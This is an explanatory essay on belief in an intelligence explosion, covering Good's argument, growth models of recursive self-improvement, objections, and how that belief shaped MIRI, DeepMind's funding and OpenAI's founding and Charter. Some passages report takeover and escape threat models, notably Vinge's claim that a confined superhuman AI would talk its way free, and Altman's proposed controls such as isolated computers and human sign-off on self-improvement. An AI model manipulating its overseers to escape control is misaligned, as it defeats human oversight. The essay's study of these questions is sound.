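# Belief in an intelligence explosion among AI developers and investors, and its effect on AI governance

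## What an intelligence explosion is and how believing in one could affect governance

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, each round faster than the last. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s, and for several decades it interested mainly science-fiction writers, philosophers and a few enthusiasts. It is now part of the plans of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its rival Anthropic has published an estimate of how much of its research its model Claude now leads. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, frontier developers widely expect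 automating AI research to have enormous consequences, while in many other circles almost nobody has heard of the prospect.

The terms used to discuss an intelligence explosion are loosely defined. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce new AI models. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work that makes the next AI better, but companies disagree about how much of that work AI must do. Some count any contribution from AI, while others count only a loop without humans, as Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Superintelligence, the expected product of the loop, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

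People can act on a belief in an intelligence explosion long before anyone knows whether it is true. Critics say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI already does, while others credit it with getting governments to look at AI at all. Judging between these views requires some understanding of what an intelligence explosion is and how well supported the idea is, as well as a workable definition of attention to governance.

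### Good's argument

Good had broken German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where he worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a claim about survival: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His argument about what such a machine would do takes only a few lines. Laid out step by step, it runs:

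1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

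The inference from the definition to better machines is hard to fault. It concerns what the machine can do, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. The inference does require a method of building AI that people or machines can improve. The philosopher David Chalmers made that requirement explicit when he reconstructed Good's argument. According to a forum summary of his paper "The Singularity", the step beyond human-level AI depends on an "extendible" method, and copying a human brain in software might not be one.

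Good's step from "could design even better machines" to "explosion" leaves out how long each better design takes to find. If each improvement takes longer to find than the last, progress continues but slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's "unquestionably" and responds that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop hits a bottleneck.

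Writers who quote Good tend to leave out his opening sentence, in which he claims that survival depends on building the machine early, and his proviso that the machine be docile. The documentary maker James Barrat complains of this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation devoted to the dangers of such machines, ends the quotation just before the proviso. The omitted parts matter most for governance, and they conflict, since the opening sentence implies that delay is dangerous and the proviso implies that haste is.

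Good felt that tension himself. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) said that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, when he received an award for computer pioneers. In it, Good compared people to lemmings and suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He had come to favour the opposite policy because he thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

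### Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the idea a wider frame and a more famous name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the world stop working. Good's machine was only one way to get there. Vinge also allowed for large computer networks that "wake up", for links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and for biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and based that window largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. (Good's own forecast, which Vinge quotes, was that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.)

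Vinge did not expect an intelligent machine of the kind Good described to be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail too, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. He also argued that the competitive advantage of automation is so great that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Yet he thought people could still influence the conditions under which the change began. If the change never came, he expected hardware progress to level off because nobody could automate the design work that kept it going.

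In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends exponential trends in the price and performance of computing until machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. His argument depends mainly on these trends, which a reader can accept without having any view on whether a particular program could redesign itself.

Cunningham and colleagues trace the popularity of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to 2001 and 2008 writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical account, describes his "seed AI" as a starting system that can produce an improved version of itself, which can then do the same. Unlike Good's machine, which has to surpass people at everything before the explosion starts, a seed AI only has to be good enough at improving AI. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky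 co-founded, suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that needed new insight, rather than a hardware problem that would be solved by Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

A government that accepts Kurzweil's version can watch chips and computing power and expect years of notice, but a seed AI could rapidly improve itself inside one company, on machines the company already owns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that most proposals for governing AI regulate hardware, and that fast software progress would soon make their thresholds out of date.

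### A simple growth model

Forethought, a research organisation, uses a model of the software-only case that is small enough to work by hand. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking a fixed stock of chips can do. Let R be all the research effort that people or machines have ever put into improving it. With suitable units,

A = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times A doubles whenever R doubles. A low r means that improvements get harder to find quickly.

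While humans do the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, the research done each month grows in proportion to A, because better software on the same chips amounts to more researchers. Each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the systems start it with software twice as good, so they work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

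Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months, which is about the pace at which Forethought estimates AI software was already gaining in efficiency when it published. The value of r then decides everything else:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | about 27 years |
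| 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | about 26 months |

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 6 / (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. Growth without limit is physically impossible, so r must fall at some point, and it reaches zero at the limit of what the chips can do. Forethought replies that nobody has a good reason to place this limit just above the first systems that can automate AI research.

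AI could still improve a lot if r is below 1. Forethought thinks automation might cut the first doubling time to about a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would produce a gain of about thirtyfold in a little under a year, starting from systems that could already do the work of AI researchers. During that year, officials might find it hard to tell whether progress was slowing down or an intelligence explosion was under way.

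Cunningham and colleagues reach the same dividing line using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both direct and indirect effects. In the simple model, the total elasticity is 2 − 1/r, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In a fuller model that they have tried to calibrate, acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is about 9% and rising.

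### Objections and replies

The model already accounts for diminishing returns, so that objection depends on the value of r. Forethought takes its estimates largely from Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI. Epoch's median estimates of r are 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Forethought adds an allowance for gains in ability that efficiency figures don't measure, and its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

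However, those histories come from years when computing power was growing fast. New chips let researchers run more experiments and try methods at new scales, so some of the apparent return on research may be a return on hardware. With hardware held fixed, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range with 1 well inside it.

How much compute limits an intelligence explosion depends on how well research labour can substitute for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a first empirical estimate, but the result differs between its two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so large numbers of automated researchers could keep progress accelerating on the same chips. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are almost perfect complements, so adding researchers without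 adding chips would achieve little. Both estimates rely on limited data on research compute and wages.

Forethought argues that AI developers could work around limited compute mostly by using it more efficiently. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could use spare time to catch bugs before a run begins or to work on improvements that need little compute. Efficiency gains could also shorten training, which takes months for a new model. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, a developer can use a factor of three to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model. Training time would therefore probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. These workarounds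 are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they would be enough at the scale in question, and Forethought treats both bottlenecks as open questions.

Another objection is that some tasks resist automation. Toner and colleagues name it after Amdahl's law, the rule in computer science that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If humans must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI on the other nine-tenths makes the whole only ten times faster. In their "expanding pie" variant, human researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and that AI cannot yet do.

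The usual reply is that the share of tasks only humans can do may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this share as falling by a fixed percentage with each 1% rise in the level of technology, so better AI keeps reducing the limit on its own progress. By Amdahl's law, cutting the human share from a tenth to a twentieth raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to twentyfold. Salvaggio doubts that the share will shrink so easily. He argues that recent gains come from training on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and that choosing a research question is not one of them. He cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers. They managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. This is fair evidence about the agents of mid-2026,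 but it cannot show how quickly later ones will improve, an objection Salvaggio anticipates.

Even if the feedback loop in AI research were complete, its effects might not spread to other fields for a while. Workshop participants disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would be as capable in biology, manufacturing or politics, where data are scarce and trial and error is slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers one way to estimate how much such limits would slow research. Labour accounts for roughly 70% of spending on research and development, which suggests that research effort grows with the amount of thinking raised to the power of 0.7. Ten times as much thinking, with the same laboratories and equipment, would then yield about five times the research effort. The paper still forecasts an explosion in technology generally, followed by one in industry,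 and most of the policy challenges it describes arise from the technological explosion.

More data may not soon settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence. For example, people who expect a plateau point out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, but people who expect an explosion blame the software tools and predict that models will catch up quickly. The participants differed widely on the odds of an explosion, though most accepted that one was possible and that preparation should begin now. Policymakers will therefore probably be acting on someone's belief about an explosion for some time.

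### What counts as governance attention

Governance attention is the money, staff, agenda time, legal text and public concern that people give to governing AI. All of these can be measured, but some less reliably than others. Regulators' budgets and foundations' grants show money, but companies rarely separate spending on safety from spending on making a product work. Researchers can count staff or track who moves between teams. Summit programmes and the records of parliamentary hearings show agenda time. The amount of legal text is a poor measure, because a single binding duty with a penalty counts for more than many pages of preamble, and a failed bill has no legal force. Surveys, news coverage and search traffic measure public concern, and experiments can test whether reading one kind of warning changes how much people worry about another.

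Totals for AI governance work can mislead because they combine at least two kinds of present work. One addresses present harms, those caused by AI already in use, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and invasion of privacy. The other is frontier oversight, which means testing the most capable models, securing them against theft, auditing their developers, reporting incidents and limiting releases. Inspectors and engineers already do frontier oversight on existing models, a fact obscured when people describe the dispute as one between present and future problems, as they often do.

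Belief in an intelligence explosion can raise the total attention given to AI governance while lowering the share given to present harms. If a regulator with 100 staff, all working on discrimination and fraud, moves 20 of them to testing frontier models, total attention is unchanged and a fifth fewer people work on present harms. If the legislature instead pays for 20 new testers, the same 100 people still work on present harms, but their share of the staff drops from 100% to 83%. A critic who looks at shares and a defender who looks at headcounts could both describe the second case correctly and still disagree about whether anything had been taken away from work on present harms. Some measures, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, help with both present harms and the risks of frontier models.

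The belief can also change what frontier AI oversight focuses on. Forethought wants developers to measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders, to test whether models can automate AI research, and to commit not to exceed a set pace of acceleration without precautions. A regulator who thought an explosion impossible would have little reason to ask for that commitment. Toner and colleagues note that the early transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on indicators of automated research.

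There are five main ways in which the belief could change what people do about governance:

- Urgency: someone who expects little warning puts money and staff into safeguards now, because waiting for clear signs could mean acting too late.
- Crowding out: a legislator, journalist or funder with limited time spends it on superintelligence and has less left for discrimination or fraud.
- Racing: someone who thinks that whoever first automates AI research will win a decisive lead opposes any rule that might slow their own side, much as Vinge expected bans to hand the prize to somebody else.
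- Fatalism: someone who concludes, as Good did in 1998, that nobody can stop the machines from taking over sees little point in trying to govern them.
- Leaving problems for a later AI to solve: a developer presses on with a safety problem unsolved in the hope that automated researchers will solve it, a hope already present in Good's docile machine that explains how to control it and again in OpenAI's remark, which the Los Angeles Times carried, that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

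## The Singularity Institute and the first investors, 2000 to 2017

In the 1990s, people who took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously mostly met on mailing lists. One was the Extropians list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body. The list hosted a two-week debate about the singularity in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge took part, as did Yudkowsky, who turned 19 during the debate.

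Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined a "Singularity Institute" that would borrow the world's spare computing power in 2007 to test an AI, and would keep the word "Singularity" out of the press release. A few months later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed finishing a seed AI by 2010, or by 2005 if possible. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would build an industry on it, starting with tools to help programmers find bugs, and a nonprofit institute would eventually rent supercomputers to run the final program.

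He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He believed a superhuman AI had to arrive first to prevent that. This was already an argument for racing, though against another technology rather than another company or country.

Yudkowsky wanted to keep governments out of the project. He wrote that the easiest path required "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and "no interference from politicians", and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. If legislators tried to regulate AI, he thought supporters should oppose or evade the rules, and that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

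Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. He posted news of it to SL4, a mailing list started that February and named after "Shock Level Four", the most alarming level on his scale of ideas about the future.

### From speed to safety

The institute, now called MIRI, says it first tried to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It says it turned to safety around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong.

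The institute's shift toward safety was gradual. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already described how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. But the institute didn't slow down, and a month later it formally launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky explained why he finally stopped in a blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Even after he accepted that an AI needed friendly goals, he had not really believed that the project could fail. In late 2002 he concluded that his early proposals, so far as they were coherent, would have killed him. He had known that he might be making a fundamental mistake, but had constructed careful arguments for going ahead anyway. He had also argued that less careful projects would win if he delayed. He now saw that the best available project could still be unsafe, and that he had to admit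 he was not ready to write code.

The institute cancelled Flare in 2003 but was slower to update its website. Nova (2004), in *The Singularity Institute*, quoted the site as still describing the institute as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

American nonprofits state their purpose in their annual tax filings, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the institute's wording over the years:

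| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", by research, publicity and advice, and build such an intelligence "as necessary" |

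By 2013 the institute mainly aimed to influence AI that other people might build, but it had not given up on building one itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a forum post, criticizes MIRI's plan from around that year to create a world-altering Friendly AI. For more than its first decade, then, the institute's turn to safety meant that it intended to build the machine more carefully. Only later did it oppose anyone building one. MIRI now wants AI development to stop until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which would require the kind of government interference that its founder had once planned to evade.

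### The Singularity Summits

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and soon attracted wealthy supporters. That winter, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, offered to match donations up to $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisors in February 2006. In May 2006, the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, in cooperation with Thiel and Kurzweil.

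The Summit took place every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. Kurzweil was a regular speaker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at the first one, Google's research director Peter Norvig at the second, and Chalmers in 2009. The organisers invited critics as well. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, recalls being the "token skeptic" in San Jose in 2008, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers and pointed out that medicine had made little progress against cancer or schizophrenia.

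Donors paid for the early Summits, which were free to attend. The 2007 event cost about $100,000, according to the institute's tax filings. That year, Thiel gave the institute $125,000 and two other donors gave a total of about $200,000. These gifts made up most of its donations. From 2008 the institute charged for tickets and took sponsors, and by 2010 the Summit was making money.

Famous people who spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit did not necessarily share its beliefs. In an interview published by Open Philanthropy (2011), the funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the interviewer told the institute that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission. GiveWell had published *Singularity Summit* (2010) because readers had asked several times whether the institute was worth a donation, and in 2012 it declined to recommend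 the institute. The institute was nevertheless proud of its reach. Its 2011 strategic plan quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic, on the "tremendous currency" of ideas about the singularity among influential technologists in Silicon Valley.

The Summits probably mattered more for the meetings they made possible than for the talks, and one of those meetings helped DeepMind raise money.

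### How DeepMind found its investors

Shane Legg had been interested in machine superintelligence for years before he co-founded DeepMind. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, he worked at Webmind, a startup founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later became the Singularity Institute's director of research. Legg then studied under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. He finished his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch awarded him a $10,000 prize.

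That September, Legg objected to Yudkowsky's new caution in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to win. He also thought that safety researchers without a concrete design would miss important problems. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome faster. Legg and Yudkowsky had similar beliefs about what was coming, and in 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, but they disagreed about whether the safety work should come first.

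Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, at University College London, where both were researching neuroscience. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build general AI. As Neuron Makers explains, the company planned years of fundamental research with no product, which made it almost impossible to fund by the usual standards of venture capital.

Hassabis and Legg therefore looked for someone who already believed in the goal. Both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, and they met Thiel at a party at his house. Hassabis has said that he started by talking about chess, which Thiel also played, instead of pitching the company, and that Thiel invited them back to discuss the company. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first backers.

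Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, invested in DeepMind through a fund that missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He is sometimes described as a founding investor, which he corrected in a reply to a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Tallinn credits MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk, and he has said that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on them and to speak up for safety. His DeepMind stake gave him a reason to take part in discussions but no power to block decisions. During the winter of 2010–11, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, also offered to match gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000.

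Yudkowsky's contribution to DeepMind's founding is uncertain. A comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* refers to an article that credits him with introducing Legg to general AI, through a talk in 2000, and with the introduction to Thiel. The commenter distinguishes these contacts from MIRI's plan to build an AI, and doubts that the plan did much to speed up the race. That seems right, since Hassabis probably did not start DeepMind to beat a small nonprofit that had stopped writing code.

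The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, argues much more broadly that the race to build general AI "directly emerged" from transhumanism and related ideologies, and was about utopia before it was about profit (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, 2025). DeepMind's early history partly supports this. Legg came through those circles, and Thiel had been funding them for years. But Hassabis came from games and neuroscience, and the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing also invested. The network funded DeepMind when few others would have, so it may well have brought the company forward by some years. Someone might still have tried to build general AI without that network, especially once neural networks began to beat older methods in 2012.

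### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $400 million, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people. Tallinn's 1% stake would have been worth at least $4 million. The press reported at the time that DeepMind's founders had made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology.

Google did not publish this board's membership, its rules or any of its decisions. The board reportedly met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and would help found OpenAI later that year. Later reports described a signed agreement that would give the board control over general AI if DeepMind ever built it. If those reports are accurate, DeepMind's founders had obtained an unusually strong promise from a buyer. But nobody outside Google could tell whether the board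 could enforce the agreement, or whether it had ever changed a decision.

DeepMind handled more immediate concerns differently. In 2016 its health business, which made software for hospitals, appointed a separate panel of outside reviewers, named them and let them publish their findings. One controversy for the panel to review was a London hospital trust's decision to give DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator found in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law by doing so. In October, DeepMind set up a research unit on ethics and society, whose topics included privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI. It also named the unit's outside fellows, and LittleSis lists one of them, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres.

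The company that arranged a secret board for a future general AI also had public bodies for present harms, so concern about the future does not appear to have crowded out concern about the present. The hospital case, however, may have done more than anyone's convictions to bring about the public bodies. The difference in openness is harder to excuse. The patient records were covered by a data protection law that a regulator could enforce, while general AI was covered only by an agreement between the company and its new owner.

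### Kurzweil's university and Son's fund

Others saw the singularity as a reason for optimism. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which operated from a NASA research park in Silicon Valley and counted Google as an early backer. Despite its name, it ran courses for entrepreneurs and executives, teaching them about technologies it expected to improve exponentially and how they might use these to solve problems and build businesses.

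In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit from the Singularity Institute. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, welcomed the sale because he thought the event had always suited the university better. The same month, Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. His decades of experience in speech and text recognition were reason enough for a search company to hire him, but The Honest Broker's *How Did Silicon Valley Turn into a Creepy Cult?* treats the appointment as a warning sign about the company's beliefs.

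The Singularity Institute gave up its name a month later. Yudkowsky wrote that the word "Singularity" had acquired "unsavory connotations" and that his own version had little to do with Moore's Law. Kurzweil had discussed the dangers of AI in his books, but he expected people to merge with machines and thought things would probably turn out well. Anyone who agreed with him had much less reason to fund research on controlling AI.

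Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, cited the singularity as his reason for raising the largest technology fund ever. In speeches in 2017 he predicted that within about 30 years a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000, and said this was why he was hurrying to raise and invest money. That May, SoftBank announced $93 billion in commitments to its Vision Fund, nearly half from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Son accepted that people might misuse superintelligent machines, but he expected the machines to be partners, and he based his case for the fund on investing early, not on safety.

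It's hard to know how much the idea of the singularity influenced Son's decisions, because such a grand vision helps to raise large sums. The fund also put billions into ride-hailing and shared offices, which an investor could back without any particular view about superintelligence. Thiel's investment in DeepMind is better evidence of belief, since he had donated to the Singularity Institute for years with no prospect of a return.

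### Safety research and the first general AI company

Thiel and Tallinn each helped to fund both the first organisation devoted to the safety of superintelligent AI and the first well-funded company that aimed to build general AI. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both men, or their foundations, among donors who have given at least $500,000. The belief that superintelligence was possible made both causes look worthwhile, but it gave donors no way to judge which would have the larger effect. A company could sell itself to Google and then use Google's computers and pay Google salaries, while safety research had no such buyer.

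Safety work did grow. According to Timelines, the Summits played a key part in interesting the physicist Max Tegmark in AI risk. He and Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that MIRI's Nate Soares later called the turning point for interest among leading academics. MIRI also contributed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research, and in 2017 it granted a further $3.75 million over three years.

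There is little sign that this money took funding away from work on discrimination, privacy or jobs. The early donors were mostly futurists and technology investors interested in superintelligence, and the sums were small until near the end of the period. Governments also gained little from the money, because MIRI spent these years on mathematics and building a community. As a result, belief in an intelligence explosion led to almost no testing, audits or release limits for frontier AI.

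The safety research was also only weakly connected to the systems that the investors were funding. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant predicted that the easiest and fastest route to general AI would be some "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, very different from a system designed for safety from the start. DeepMind was already training neural networks to play video games, but MIRI continued to work mainly on the mathematics of idealised agents. In July 2016 MIRI announced a research agenda for machine learning systems, but a year later it said it would do relatively little work on that agenda because two of the researchers had left and a third was on leave.

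## OpenAI's promises about superintelligence, 2015 to 2025

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought ideas that had circulated around the Singularity Institute to a far larger audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) calls the book a dense meditation that nevertheless became a bestseller. The article summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, even nuclear weapons. Brundage, who later became a policy adviser at OpenAI, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* (*Taking superintelligence seriously*, 2015).

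Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who had both read the book, helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. Musk had recommended it on Twitter in 2014. Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. OpenAI is a useful test of whether belief in an intelligence explosion produces lasting commitments, because Altman stated his beliefs publicly before he had an AI company to defend.

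Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought self-improving software might look slow for years and "then all of a sudden go vertical", but that the change might also be so gradual that people barely noticed it. He also argued, as Bostrom had, that a machine could wipe people out without malice while pursuing some other goal. Altman thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

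Altman asked governments to regulate AI in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates to the first week of March. He wanted companies to periodically show a new American agency what their systems could do. Beyond some checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. He also answered the objection that regulation would let another country develop the technology first, saying that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel American companies' huge head start.

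### "Someone other than Google"

Less than three months later, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation. By June he was planning a public letter on regulation, but did not want to release it until the new lab was under way. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

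The founders particularly feared Google's DeepMind. Musk wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and described its philosophy as one mind to rule the world. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes a November 2015 email in which Musk reasoned that if AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". He meant building AI himself and distributing it widely.

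Altman also suggested a Safety Board that would hold a "second key", meaning that nothing dangerous could be released without its approval. He and Musk would have been its first two members, so the people running the project would also have controlled that approval.

OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely was hard to reconcile with belief in an intelligence explosion. Days after OpenAI launched, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared the plan to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted much of the criticism in a private email. He wrote that if AI could improve very suddenly, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build an unsafe version. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was right for now, especially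 for recruitment. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, soon drafted an answer for the magazine *Wired* acknowledging that OpenAI might one day withhold dangerous technology. This gave the public some warning but did not disclose that openness was also useful for hiring.

By 2017 the founders wanted much more money because, according to OpenAI's own account, they had learned from their research that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Sutskever thought that within as little as four years, if they had the right algorithm, each overnight experiment might have a real chance of "waking up to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The founders discussed a for-profit company, and Musk asked for majority ownership and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman objected that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure would let Musk become the dictator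 if he chose.

Musk then said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to stay with the nonprofit. They risked losing their main backer, which is the best evidence in the emails that they would give something up for their belief. But they also had personal interests in the dispute. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from raising their concerns about control earlier, and they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

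### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. He wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. He may well have been sincere and also seen that the position was useful for hiring and for influence with governments.

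OpenAI formalized the promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with the project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

Few companies have made a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it has come, and the clause leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause also suits a race with one clear leader better than one with several strong competitors, which is what developed. If OpenAI stood down in favour of Anthropic, for example, Google would still be competing with both. OpenAI has never announced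 that it was applying the clause.

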